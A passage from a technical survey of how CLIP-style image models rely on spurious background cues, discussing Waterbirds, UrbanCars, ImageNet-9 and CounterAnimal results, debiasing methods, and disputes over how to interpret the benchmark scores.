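The worst-group accuracy is 50.7%, for waterbirds on land. The plain average of the four groups is 72.7%. Many papers instead weight each group by its size in the training set, which gives a third figure:

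$$\frac{3498\cdot 94.8+184\cdot 53.4+56\cdot 50.7+1057\cdot 92.0}{4795}\approx 92.1$$

The same model therefore scores 92%, 73% or 51%, depending on the summary statistic. Low accuracy on the two mismatched groups barely affects the weighted average because they make up only 5% of the weight.

The model recognizes 92% of waterbirds when they appear on water, so it is not simply guessing, although 50.7% is about what guessing between two answers would achieve. For both kinds of bird, accuracy is about 41 points higher when the background matches the bird than when it doesn't. This gap would be 100 points for a model that used only the background, which would score 100% in the two matching groups and 0% in the other two, and zero for a model that used only the bird.

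### Why published scores disagree

Zero-shot CLIP's reported worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 23.5% in *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) to 83.6% in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025). *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) also reports a result for OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

| Paper | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 | Smaller vision transformer |
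|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, standard prompt | 41.0% | 27.6% | 27.5% (ViT-B/32) |
| Ye and colleagues, average of 80 prompts | 48.4% | 33.3% | 23.5% (ViT-B/32) |
| Yang and colleagues | 44.9% | 34.0% (336-pixel version) | – |
| Păduraru and colleagues | – | 35.2% | – |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | – | – | 50.7% (ViT-B/16) |
| Rubinstein and colleagues | 72.9% | 83.6% | – |

Some of the spread comes from the prompts. When Ye and colleagues picked one of the 80 prompts at random, ViT-L/14 averaged 39.6%, 12 points more than with the standard prompt. Averaging all 80 prompts worked better than picking one at random for the ResNet-50, but worse for both vision transformers.

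Papers with similar set-ups report similar scores. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's 80 prompt templates, and their two scores are within 4 points of those that Ye and colleagues got by averaging 80 prompts. The scores in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* are about 25 points higher for the ResNet-50 and 50 points higher for ViT-L/14. As a result, ViT-L/14 has the higher worst-group score in that paper, while the ResNet-50 does in the other two papers that tested both.

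The choice of network can't explain this, because the other teams apparently tested the same ones. That leaves the class names, the prompts and the version of the dataset. The class name "landbird" is a rare word, so the text encoder has probably seen few captions that contain it, and a more familiar name could give quite different results. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, list three classes for Waterbirds instead of two. The images can differ too. Balasubramanian and colleagues rebuilt the dataset and left out backgrounds that already contained birds, because a gull on the water behind a pasted sparrow makes the label ambiguous.

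Some published CLIP scores on Waterbirds are for models that have trained on the dataset, so they are poor evidence of zero-shot performance. Yang and colleagues froze both encoders and trained only the final projections into the shared embedding space. With CLIP's own loss, this raised the large model's worst-group accuracy from 34.0% to 89.7%. With an ordinary classification loss, worst-group accuracy reached only 58.1%, although the weighted average was 96.8%.

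Even between two zero-shot models, a lower worst-group score need not mean a stronger reliance on the background. Here are the four accuracies that Yang and colleagues report for their larger model:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 99.3% | 90.2% |
| Waterbirds | 34.0% | 55.6% |

This model has low accuracy on waterbirds even against water backgrounds, and it tends to label images "landbird" whatever they show. Its accuracy on waterbirds is 22 points lower on land than on water, compared with a 41-point drop for the ViT-B/16 model above. Its worst-group accuracy is 17 points lower than that model's, yet the background seems to affect it less. Worst-group accuracy reflects both the effect of the background and any general preference for one label, and separating the two requires all four group accuracies.

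Comparisons of worst-group scores within a paper are fairly reliable because the class names, prompts and images stay fixed. A difference of 20 or even 50 points between papers may have nothing to do with the models.

### Why CLIP fails on a dataset it never saw

Zero-shot CLIP must have learned the link between birds and backgrounds from its own training data, like the link between snowplows and snow. Images on the web mostly show landbirds among trees and waterbirds on water.

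Ye and colleagues explain how captions turn this into a bias. A photograph of a landbird in a forest may be captioned only "a photo of a landbird". Training pulls the caption's embedding toward that of the whole picture, including the forest. After many such pairs, the text embedding for "landbird" partly matches forests, so a forest background raises the score for "landbird" even if the bird is a gull.

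A simplified calculation shows where the bias can sit. Suppose an image embedding x is the sum of a part that describes the bird and a part that describes the background. If y_w and y_l are the text embeddings for "waterbird" and "landbird", the difference between the two scores is:

$$x\cdot(y_w-y_l)=x_{\text{bird}}\cdot(y_w-y_l)+x_{\text{background}}\cdot(y_w-y_l)$$

The model classifies the image as "waterbird" if the total is positive. Suppose a gull contributes 0.02, a lake contributes 0.03 and a forest contributes −0.03. When the gull is on the lake, the total is 0.05, and with CLIP's scale of 100 the probability of "waterbird" is 99%. When the gull is in front of the forest, the total is −0.01, and the probability falls to 27%.

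The background term disappears if the image embedding contains nothing about the background, or if the difference between the two text embeddings is orthogonal to the part that encodes it. The bias therefore depends on both encoders, and a correction can be applied to either one. Recording the forest is not itself an error, because the image encoder needs that information to match captions such as "a duck in the woods".

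Ranasinghe and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the image side. They argue that CLIP localizes objects poorly and so easily confuses them with their surroundings, and they claim that their CLIPpy model, which localizes objects better, is more robust on Waterbirds.

CLIP doesn't share every known bias of classifiers trained on other data. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, contains few blond men, and classifiers trained on it often get their hair color wrong. Yang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy for that group in CLIP and dropped the dataset from their study. In the results of Ye and colleagues, ViT-L/14 had an average accuracy of 80.5% on CelebA and a worst-group accuracy of 74.0%. The gap was much larger on Waterbirds, where the figures were 88.6% and 27.6%.

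### UrbanCars and ImageNet-9

UrbanCars extends the idea of Waterbirds to two misleading cues at once. The classes are city cars and country cars. Each image combines a car with an urban or rural background and an extra object typical of one setting, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. This makes eight groups, and in the hardest ones both cues point to the wrong class.

ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and musical instrument. In its "mixed-rand" version, each object appears on a background from an image of a randomly chosen class. The usual score is plain accuracy, and random guessing would give 11%.

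Rubinstein and colleagues tested the same two CLIP models on all three datasets:

| Test | Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 72.9% | 83.6% |
| UrbanCars | Worst-group accuracy | 64.8% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | Accuracy | 81.1% | 91.9% |

The larger model does better on every test, most clearly on UrbanCars. The ImageNet-9 figures are hard to interpret on their own, because either the background or a difficult object may cause a wrong answer. When the team masked out the background, using the true label to choose the mask, ViT-L/14's accuracy rose only to 95.2%, so random backgrounds seem to do it little harm. A random background is also a mild test. A concert stage behind a fish removes the fish's usual context, but it may not suggest any of the other eight classes strongly enough to change the model's answer.

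### Cues that nobody planted

All three datasets test cues that their designers chose in advance. Other researchers have searched for cues that CLIP relies on but that no one deliberately built into a dataset.

Yang and colleagues searched ImageNet with a second model that detects and names objects. For every class and every object that turned up in its pictures, they compared CLIP's accuracy with and without the object. A large difference marked the object as suspicious, and a person then judged whether it belonged to the class. This last step is necessary because CLIP may also do better on taxis that are yellow, and yellow is a reasonable clue for a taxi. These are the cues they report for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP:

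| Class | Cue | Usual wrong answer without the cue | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby pacifier | Baby | Water bottle | 62 points |
| Can opener | Can | Letter opener | 45 points |
| Eraser | Hand | Pencil case | 19 points |
| Whistle | Ring | Padlock | 15 points |
| Pencil sharpener | Pencil | Pencil case | 8 points |

Without a baby in the picture, CLIP often mistook a pacifier for a water bottle. Elsewhere in the paper, the accuracy loss for this class is about 69 points, and accuracy on pacifiers without babies in ImageNet's validation set is 30.8%. The 30.8% figure is rough because that set has only 50 pictures per class.

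The pictures with and without babies may also differ in other ways. A pacifier in a baby's mouth faces the camera in its most familiar position, whereas one without a baby may be lying on its side or still in its packaging. Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore occur because the pictures without babies are harder. Yang and colleagues support their interpretation with heatmaps in which the baby's face, rather than the pacifier, contributes most to the model's answer. These maps are approximate, but together with the accuracies they make the interpretation plausible.

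This method can find a cue only if the dataset includes pictures without it. BEE, a method by Păduraru and colleagues, avoids this requirement by examining a classifier's weights. It trains a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings of labeled images, starting each class's weights at the text embedding of the class name. Because the weights and CLIP's text embeddings occupy the same space, BEE can check which words the trained weights for "fire truck" are close to. It takes candidate words from automatically written captions, removes those that name or describe a class, and flags the ones that match one class much better than another.

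One of the cues it found for "fire truck" was "firemen". To test this cue, the team produced 1,000 pictures per prompt with an image generator. A CLIP ViT-L/14 fine-tuned on ImageNet recognized every peafowl when the prompt mentioned only a peafowl. When the prompt also mentioned firemen, the model recognized only 5.3% and labeled 93.4% as fire trucks. Its accuracy on Mexican hairless dogs fell from 47.5% to 0.9% when the dog was in the lap of a man reading a newspaper, and the most notable wrong answer was "crossword".

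These results come from a model trained on ImageNet labels, so they don't show that zero-shot CLIP makes the same mistakes. The pictures also contain two prominent subjects. ImageNet has no class for firefighters, so "fire truck" may be the closest label for one of the two. The answer is still wrong, since there is no fire truck, but the error may result as much from having to give two subjects one label as from a misleading cue.

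Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked inside zero-shot CLIP itself. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each image embedding as a combination of a few components from a list of 30,000, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. They then estimated how much each component contributed to the score for a class name. The search flagged pictures that scored high for a class they didn't belong to, with a component contributing far more than it does for true members of the class. After inspecting these by hand, the team sorted the failures into four kinds:

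| Cause of the high score | Cases |
|---|---|
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Words with several meanings | 76 |
| Spurious visual cues | 57 |
| Text visible in the image | 21 |

Two thirds of the cases come from the language of the class names rather than anything misleading in the picture. The counts don't measure how often these problems occur, because each case is a component that the search flagged, whether it affects many pictures or few, and the cues the team tested include 50 that earlier researchers had already found in ImageNet.

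Text in images is the rarest of the four, but it causes CLIP more trouble than one would expect from the count. Dreyer and colleagues measured how well the model's scores separated true members of a class from the misleading pictures, and compared this with linear classifiers trained on the same image embeddings. Zero-shot CLIP did better than the linear classifiers on spurious cues but clearly worse on ambiguous names and visible text. Since both methods used the same image embeddings, the information needed to tell the pictures apart was in those embeddings, and the problem was the text embedding of the class name.

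Longer class descriptions and extra templates improved the separation for ambiguous words and visible text but made no measurable difference for spurious cues. Prompts have a large effect on Waterbirds, but that test uses a different measure. Separation depends on how one class's scores rank the pictures, while accuracy on Waterbirds depends on which of two class scores is higher. New wording can make a model answer "landbird" less often in general, which changes its worst-group accuracy without reducing its reliance on forest backgrounds. Some of the gains from prompts on Waterbirds may come from this general shift in answers.

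Linear classifiers on CLIP-style embeddings are common in specialized fields, where spurious cues can do harm. Dreyer and colleagues trained one to detect melanoma from the embeddings of a model for skin images and found that the classifier treated a reddish tint as evidence against cancer. When they made the images redder, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. They then retrained the classifier while randomly varying the embeddings along the direction that represents redness, which reduced the drop in accuracy from 21 points to 5.

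### Correcting the bias without retraining

Several methods try to reduce the influence of backgrounds without changing CLIP's weights. Balasubramanian and colleagues edit the image embedding, which in a vision transformer is a sum of contributions from parts such as the attention heads in the last few layers. To find the parts that encode location, they take the text embeddings of words such as "forest", "beach" and "marsh" and measure which contributions vary with how well the image matches those words. They then replace the contribution of each of the ten parts most specific to location with its average over the dataset, so the embedding carries less information about where each picture was taken.

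| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 50.7% | 74.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 53.4% | 74.4% |
| Waterbirds on water | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Landbirds on land | 94.8% | 85.7% |

Worst-group accuracy rises by almost 24 points, and the unweighted average across groups rises from 72.7% to 79.0%. But accuracy falls by 9 to 11 points for birds in their usual surroundings, where the background had been helping. If the groups are weighted by their proportions in the training set, overall accuracy falls from 92.1% to 84.2%. The correction is therefore worthwhile only for users who expect many mismatched pictures or for whom errors on those pictures are especially serious. It also requires knowing that location is the problem.

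SAGE, the method of Ye and colleagues, works through the text prompts and needs no such knowledge. For each image, it tries 80 prompt templates and computes the difference between the highest and lowest class similarity under each. It then classifies the image with the template that gives the largest difference. If one template gives similarities of 0.25 and 0.24 and another gives 0.22 and 0.27, SAGE uses the second.

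The reasoning behind this rule is weak. Ye and colleagues argue that prompts affected by a spurious cue leave the classes almost tied, so a large difference indicates a good prompt. But a forest background that pushes the model strongly toward "landbird" also produces a large difference, even when the bird is a waterbird. Their proof that the bias leads to wrong answers also assumes that the correct class has a probability near zero, which is hard to reconcile with a near tie. They show that templates with larger differences tend to have better worst-group accuracy, but this evidence comes from CelebA, where the bias is small. The support for SAGE therefore comes from its results, which are mixed on Waterbirds. Two of the five models in the table are related to CLIP: ALIGN, from Google, and AltCLIP, which has a different text encoder.

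| Model | Standard prompt | Average of 80 prompts | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 41.0% | 48.4% | 41.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.5% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.6% | 33.3% | 47.8% |
| ALIGN | 50.0% | 46.1% | 47.0% |
| AltCLIP | 37.2% | 29.6% | 42.6% |

SAGE adds about 20 points to worst-group accuracy for CLIP's two vision transformers and raises the average over the five models from 36.7% to 44.9%. Average accuracy over all images also rises, from 84.1% to 88.9%. However, ALIGN's worst-group accuracy falls by 3 points, and the ResNet-50 would do better with a plain average of all the prompts. Even with SAGE, every model misclassifies more than half of the images in its worst group.

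A user who knows the misleading cues can also name them in the prompts. Păduraru and colleagues added cues found by BEE to the prompts, in the form "a photo of a {class} in the {concept}", and scored each class by its best-matching prompt. A picture of a gull in a forest can then match a prompt that mentions both the waterbird and the forest. ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy rose from 35.2% to 50.3%, and its average accuracy by 2 points. Cues from three competing search methods gave worst-group accuracies between 46% and 48%, so the exact list of cues seems to matter less than naming the backgrounds at all.

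Knowing the cue doesn't guarantee an improvement, though. Ye and colleagues also tested RoboShot, which asks a language model for likely spurious features and removes them from the image embedding, and TIE*, which uses prompts that describe the spurious feature. TIE* raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 27.5% to 55.8% but lowered AltCLIP's from 37.2% to 21.0%. RoboShot raised AltCLIP's to 54.2% but lowered the ResNet-50's from 41.0% to 27.6%. Anyone using such a correction needs some labeled pictures with unusual backgrounds to check whether it helps their model.

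## CounterAnimal and the dispute over what it measures

CounterAnimal is a set of about 13,000 wildlife photographs in which each species appears on two kinds of background, one where a CLIP model usually recognizes it and one where the model fails more often. Wang, Lin and colleagues built it for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) because most standard tests target the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet and may miss the misleading associations that CLIP learned from web images.

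### From wildlife photographs to two groups

The photographs come from iNaturalist, a platform where people share observations of wildlife. Wang and colleagues searched it for animal names from ImageNet's list of classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 pictures of each animal. They manually removed pictures with a wrong label, damaged pixels or several kinds of object, and those in which the animal was mostly hidden or filled only a small part of the frame. They then gave each remaining picture one of 14 background labels, such as "snow", "grass", "sky" or "human" (for example, a beetle on someone's hand), leaving out pictures whose background was too hard to classify.

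In the last step, a CLIP ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M classified every picture, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet class names with the prompt "A photo of {label}." The team kept a species if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the species' common group, and the one with the lowest became its counter group. This left 45 species, with 7,174 pictures in the common groups and 5,926 in the counter groups. Wang and colleagues call the common groups "easy" and the counter groups "hard".

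The table shows five of the species. The first accuracy in each pair is for the common group and the second for the counter group.

| Animal | Common background | Counter background | Selecting model | OpenAI's ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | Grass | 98% → 71% | 100% → 94% |
| Vulture | Sky | Tree | 88% → 42% | 61% → 39% |
| Flamingo | Water | Sky | 80% → 55% | 63% → 17% |
| Water snake | Water | Ground | 69% → 1% | 73% → 9% |
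| Hyena | Grass | Road | 92% → 82% | 77% → 80% |

OpenAI's model has the same architecture as the model used for selection but was trained on different data. It has even more trouble with flamingos in the sky, but hardly any with polar bears on grass, and it does slightly better on hyenas when they stand on a road.

Wang and colleagues chose the "common" backgrounds by accuracy, so those backgrounds aren't necessarily the more frequent ones. To check, they used a search tool for LAION-5B, a larger collection of web images, and counted the backgrounds in the 100 best matches for each species. Polar bears appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. The common background was the more frequent one for 36 of the 44 animals with published counts, but not for Arctic foxes, which appeared on snow 23 times and on grass 26 times. Many of the counts are in single digits, but together they support the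 idea that CLIP does best on the backgrounds it saw most often.

### Drops in accuracy

The main score is the drop in accuracy from the common to the counter group, averaged over species so that those with many pictures don't dominate. Every CLIP model in the main comparison has a sizable drop, shown in the table in percentage points.

| Image encoder | LAION-400M | OpenAI | LAION-2B | DataComp-1B | DFN-2B |
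|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 30.2 | 23.5 | 24.2 | 22.2 | – |
| ViT-B/16 | 20.9 | 16.5 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 17.6 | 15.1 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | – | – | 12.6 | – | – |
| ViT-bigG/14 | – | – | 10.6 | – | – |

Larger encoders have smaller drops. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop is 24 points for the smallest encoder and 11 for the largest. More training data of the same kind helps much less. LAION-2B has about five times as many image-text pairs as LAION-400M, but the drop is only one or two points lower for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. Strictly filtered data help more, as the last two columns show.

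Much of this improvement comes with higher accuracy in general. A ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B scores 85.0% on the common group and 70.6% on the counter group. OpenAI's much larger ViT-L/14, trained on different data, scores nearly the same, at 85.4% and 70.3%. Wang and colleagues report that the benefits of size and filtering remain when they measure effective robustness, but pairs like this one suggest that a model's accuracy on the common group largely predicts its accuracy on the counter group.

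Wang and colleagues drew the most attention for concluding that models trained on ImageNet are more robust than CLIP models to the misleading backgrounds in CounterAnimal, the reverse of the usual finding. The ImageNet models' drops in accuracy range from 20.3 points for AlexNet, a network from 2012, to 7.7 points for ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network. A ResNet-50 loses 15.4 points and a ViT-B/16 loses 10.0.

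The size of this advantage is easier to judge between models that do equally well on the common group:

| ImageNet model | Common → counter | CLIP model | Common → counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 73.4% → 56.1% | ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1% → 56.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.4% → 66.1% | ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 80.9% → 63.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 81.8% → 68.2% | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% → 66.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.0% → 75.0% | ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4% → 70.3% |
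| ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% → 81.5% | ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% → 79.9% |

On CounterAnimal, the CLIP models in these pairs are level with the ImageNet models or slightly behind, by up to about 5 points. Zero-shot CLIP therefore loses the large lead it had on the ImageNet variants over ImageNet models with the same standard accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also tested two chatbots that accept images, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, which use CLIP-style image encoders. To save computation, they had the chatbots choose among only 20 names for each species, those that the selecting model confused most. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 40% to 30%, and MiniGPT-4's from 48% to 40%. These drops are smaller in percentage points than those of most CLIP models, but the chatbots started with lower accuracy. LLaVA lost a quarter of its initial accuracy, while OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost about a sixth on the same task, falling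 from 86% to 72%.

### Whether the selection was fair

Choosing pictures by one model's errors puts that model at a disadvantage, because some of the difference between its best and worst backgrounds is due to chance and won't carry over to other models. The model used for selection has the largest drop, 30 points, compared with 22 to 24 for the other models with the same architecture. Wang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by leaving out ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M when they study the effects of size and data.

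The drop also depends on the prompt. When the team replaced the single sentence with the average of OpenAI's 80 templates, the drop for the model used for the selection fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points. They conclude that the selection had fitted the prompt more than the model. All the CLIP models in the main comparison had used that same sentence, so the selection may have put them all at a disadvantage. With 80 templates, the ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B scores 85.2% on the common group and 74.3% on the counter group. The ImageNet ViT-B/16, which uses no prompt, scores almost the same, at 85.0% and 75.0%. With the single prompt, the CLIP model had been more than 4 points behind it on the counter group.

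The most direct test of fairness is to repeat the procedure with a different selecting model. Wang and colleagues did this with an ImageNet ResNet-50 and called the resulting dataset CounterAnimal-I. The table compares the drops on the two datasets in percentage points.

| Model | CounterAnimal | CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (selected CounterAnimal) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.5 | 17.1 |
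| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (selected CounterAnimal-I) | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 7.7 | 12.7 |

The ranking reverses on CounterAnimal-I, where CLIP models are generally more robust than ImageNet models of similar accuracy. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their method, because web data and ImageNet contain different spurious correlations, so the procedure finds different ones depending on which kind of model is used for the selection.

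But the three larger CLIP models in the table fit that account less well, because they have almost the same drop on both datasets. If CounterAnimal captured misleading backgrounds specific to CLIP, these models should do worse on it than on pictures chosen by a ResNet-50's errors. Only the small CLIP models consistently do. The reversal comes mostly from the ImageNet models, which all learned from the same pictures and so probably make many of the same mistakes.

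The backgrounds support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues list nine species for which both datasets have a common and a counter background, and describe the differences as large. The counter backgrounds differ for most of the nine, but the common background is the same for eight, so the two models used to select the backgrounds usually recognize an animal most easily in the same setting.

Comparing CLIP and ImageNet models on CounterAnimal alone is therefore unfair as a general ranking, just as using ImageNet-A is unfair in the other direction. The comparison does show that CLIP's advantage on the ImageNet variants doesn't extend to every natural shift. The accuracy drops of CLIP models that weren't used in the selection are better evidence than the ranking. These models lose 9 to 24 points in the main comparison, so something about the counter groups is harder for CLIP models in general.

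### Whether the contrastive loss protects against misleading backgrounds

Wang and colleagues also ask whether training on captions with a contrastive loss makes a model more robust than ordinary training on labels. Their theoretical argument uses a simplified model of the data in which each image contains two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background. The caption is generated from both numbers. The animal number is centered on +1 or −1, depending on the class. The background number is centered on +μ or −μ, and the sign of its center matches the class with probability p. Both numbers also include random noise, with standard deviation σ_a for the animal and σ_b for the background.

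The encoders are linear, and so is the loss apart from a penalty on large weights. If M is the matrix that combines the two encoders, and C is the covariance between image features and caption features in the training data, the loss and its minimum are:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\langle M,C\rangle+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2,\qquad M^*=\frac{1}{\rho}\,C$$

The constant ρ sets the strength of the penalty. When the loss is at its minimum, each combination of an image feature and a caption feature has a weight proportional to how strongly the two vary together. The same rule applies whether the image feature represents the animal or the background.

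The theorem then gives a lower bound for the error on images whose background points to the wrong class. Apart from a term that vanishes as the training set grows, it is:

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma_a^2+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_a^2)^2\,\sigma_a^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\,\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If σ_a is 1, σ_b is 0.5, μ is 2 and p is very close to 1, the fraction is −1/2.5 = −0.4, so the model gets at least about 66% of the mismatched images wrong. The corresponding formula for images with the usual background gives an accuracy of at least about 98%.

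The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. The background must match the class almost always in training, have a stronger signal than the animal, and be less noisy. Under these conditions, nearly any method that learns from correlations would rely on the background. Real backgrounds are less reliable, and most of the CLIP models in the main comparison still classify more than half of the counter group correctly. The theorem shows how a contrastive loss can produce the error, but it doesn't predict how large the error will be in CLIP. It also doesn't compare contrastive training with ordinary training, so the claim that the loss adds no robustness depends on experiments.

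The first experiment used ColoredCOCO, which places nine kinds of object on colored backgrounds. In training, 80% of the pictures in each class had the same color. In the test, the classes appeared with other colors. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on the training pictures in three ways:

| Training | Accuracy with training colors | Accuracy with changed colors |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 73.1% | 71.2% |
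| Contrastive loss, captions name the object | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| Contrastive loss, captions name the object and the color | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary classifier | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Random guessing would give 11% accuracy. The contrastive loss still gave 21% in one version, but with a ResNet-50 encoder it gave less than 1% in the same version, compared with 5% for the ordinary classifier. So neither method has a consistent advantage. Naming the color in the caption didn't help, although one might expect it to teach the model to separate the object from the background.

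The zero-shot model lost only 2 points when the colors changed, because its training data contained no such link between objects and colors. A few rounds of fine-tuning on biased pictures were enough to cause a larger drop. This fits the finding by Fang and colleagues that CLIP's robustness comes from its training images, not from its loss function.

A second experiment, with colored handwritten digits, removed the text encoder as a possible cause of failure by giving the model a perfect code for each digit and color. Contrastive and ordinary training again gave similar results. With ten digits and a color that matched 90% of the time in training, the contrastive model scored 48% and the ordinary one 52% on two digits whose colors the test reversed, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. This similarity is partly a result of the setup, because with perfect codes the contrastive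 task reduces to two ordinary classification tasks, one for the digit and one for the color.

### Removing the background

If misleading backgrounds cause the drop on CounterAnimal, removing them should make the two groups equally easy to classify. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this with OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks), the method behind their masked results on ImageNet-9. A segmentation model called HQES first divides the picture into regions, one for each object it finds. For each region, OCCAM paints everything else gray, crops a square around the region and enlarges it to the original picture's size. CLIP classifies each version, and OCCAM keeps the prediction for the one most likely to show the main object.

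With OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap between the common and counter groups fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that backgrounds contribute to the gap but may not be its main cause, and that other factors could make the counter pictures 8 to 10 points harder.

OCCAM uses the true label to choose a region, keeping the one to which CLIP gives the highest probability of the correct class. Its accuracies therefore can't represent a system in real use, where nobody knows the label. The choice could also favor a piece of background that suggests the right answer, such as a patch of water for a water snake. In a check on 100 Waterbirds pictures, this happened only 5 times, and worst-group accuracy was 96.0% with the chosen regions and 96.7% with regions known to be correct.

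On CounterAnimal, using the label to choose regions makes little difference to the gap. When Rubinstein and colleagues instead kept the region on which five CLIP models were most certain on average, the gap was 8.8 points rather than 8.5. Better segmentation mattered more. With a weaker method for finding objects, the gap fell only to 12.7 points, even when the label was used.

A more serious problem is that OCCAM changes more than the background, because cropping and enlarging also make the animal bigger and move it to the center. Wang and colleagues had removed pictures in which the animal was small, but they didn't match the two groups for size or position. A dung beetle on a hand may take up less of the picture than one on the ground. If animals in the counter group are smaller or farther from the center on average, enlarging them would narrow the gap even if the background had no effect.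 The 6.5 points that OCCAM removes would then overstate the background's influence.

The remaining 8.5 points are uncertain in the other direction, because a vulture among branches is harder to cut out cleanly than one against the sky, and poor masks may therefore hurt the counter group more. To separate these effects, one could crop and enlarge the animals in the same way but leave the pixels around them unchanged.

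AlphaCLIP, a modified CLIP model, avoids the cropping by taking the mask as an extra input that marks where to look, leaving the picture unchanged. Marking the animal raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 84.4% on the common group and from 62.0% to 69.2% on the counter group, so the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This small change may mean that the background matters little, or that AlphaCLIP continues to use it, since the background is still in the picture. On Waterbirds, AlphaCLIP reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 96.0% when OCCAM used the same masks to remove the background, and Rubinstein and colleagues infer that backgrounds still influence AlphaCLIP a little.

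Rubinstein and colleagues repeated the test with gray backgrounds on all the CLIP models in Wang and colleagues' study, and more than 5 points of the gap remained for every model. Two of the models with the smallest initial gaps were ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B and a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B. Removing the background barely changed their gaps, which stayed near 10 and 6 points respectively.

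Plausibly, 6 to 10 points of the gap arise because the pictures are harder for whatever reason, and the weaker models lose further points because of the background. Filtering the training data would then have removed most of the loss due to the background. This would also explain why good ImageNet models still lose 8 to 10 points on CounterAnimal, although web images didn't influence their training.

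### Tracing errors to parts of the picture

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) raise a related objection to CounterAnimal in *Concept Regions Matter*. They argue that the correctness of an answer doesn't show whether the model relied on the animal or the background. They therefore developed Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), which estimates which parts of a picture contribute most to CLIP's answer.

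CCI first sorts the image's patch tokens into clusters with similar vectors. The paper's examples use seven clusters, so one might cover a bird's body, another the water, and another the bank. CCI then runs the image encoder once for each cluster, blocking attention to that cluster's patches by setting their attention scores to minus infinity in every layer. This gives those patches a weight of zero after the softmax, so the encoder has to build the image embedding from the other patches.

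If s is the original similarity between the image and a class name, and s_k is the similarity with cluster k blocked, the importance of the cluster is its share of the total fall in similarity:

$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}(s-s_j)}$$

Suppose the original similarity is 0.28, and blocking three clusters in turn gives 0.24, 0.27 and 0.28. The similarity falls by 0.04, 0.01 and 0, so the clusters get weights of 80%, 20% and 0%. Coloring each patch by the weight of its cluster produces a heatmap.

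Agarwal and colleagues checked the heatmaps by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with noise and tracking how fast CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell. Accuracy fell faster with CCI than with any other method they tested, averaging 18% over the whole process, compared with 25% for the next best method. The CCI maps therefore pick out regions that CLIP's answers depend on.

To sort CLIP's errors, the team computed a heatmap for each one, using the class CLIP had predicted. A segmentation model marked the foreground and background, and the error counted as background-driven if the heatmap overlapped more with the background. For the other errors, the team gave the language model GPT-4o the names of the true and predicted classes and asked whether the two looked alike. If the output was "similar", the error counted as a confusion between similar classes.

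A ViT-B/16 CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the common pictures and 46.6% of the counter pictures. Agarwal and colleagues attribute 6.23% of the errors in the common group and 7.26% of those in the counter group to the background. Confusions between similar classes account for 60.4% of errors across the whole dataset.

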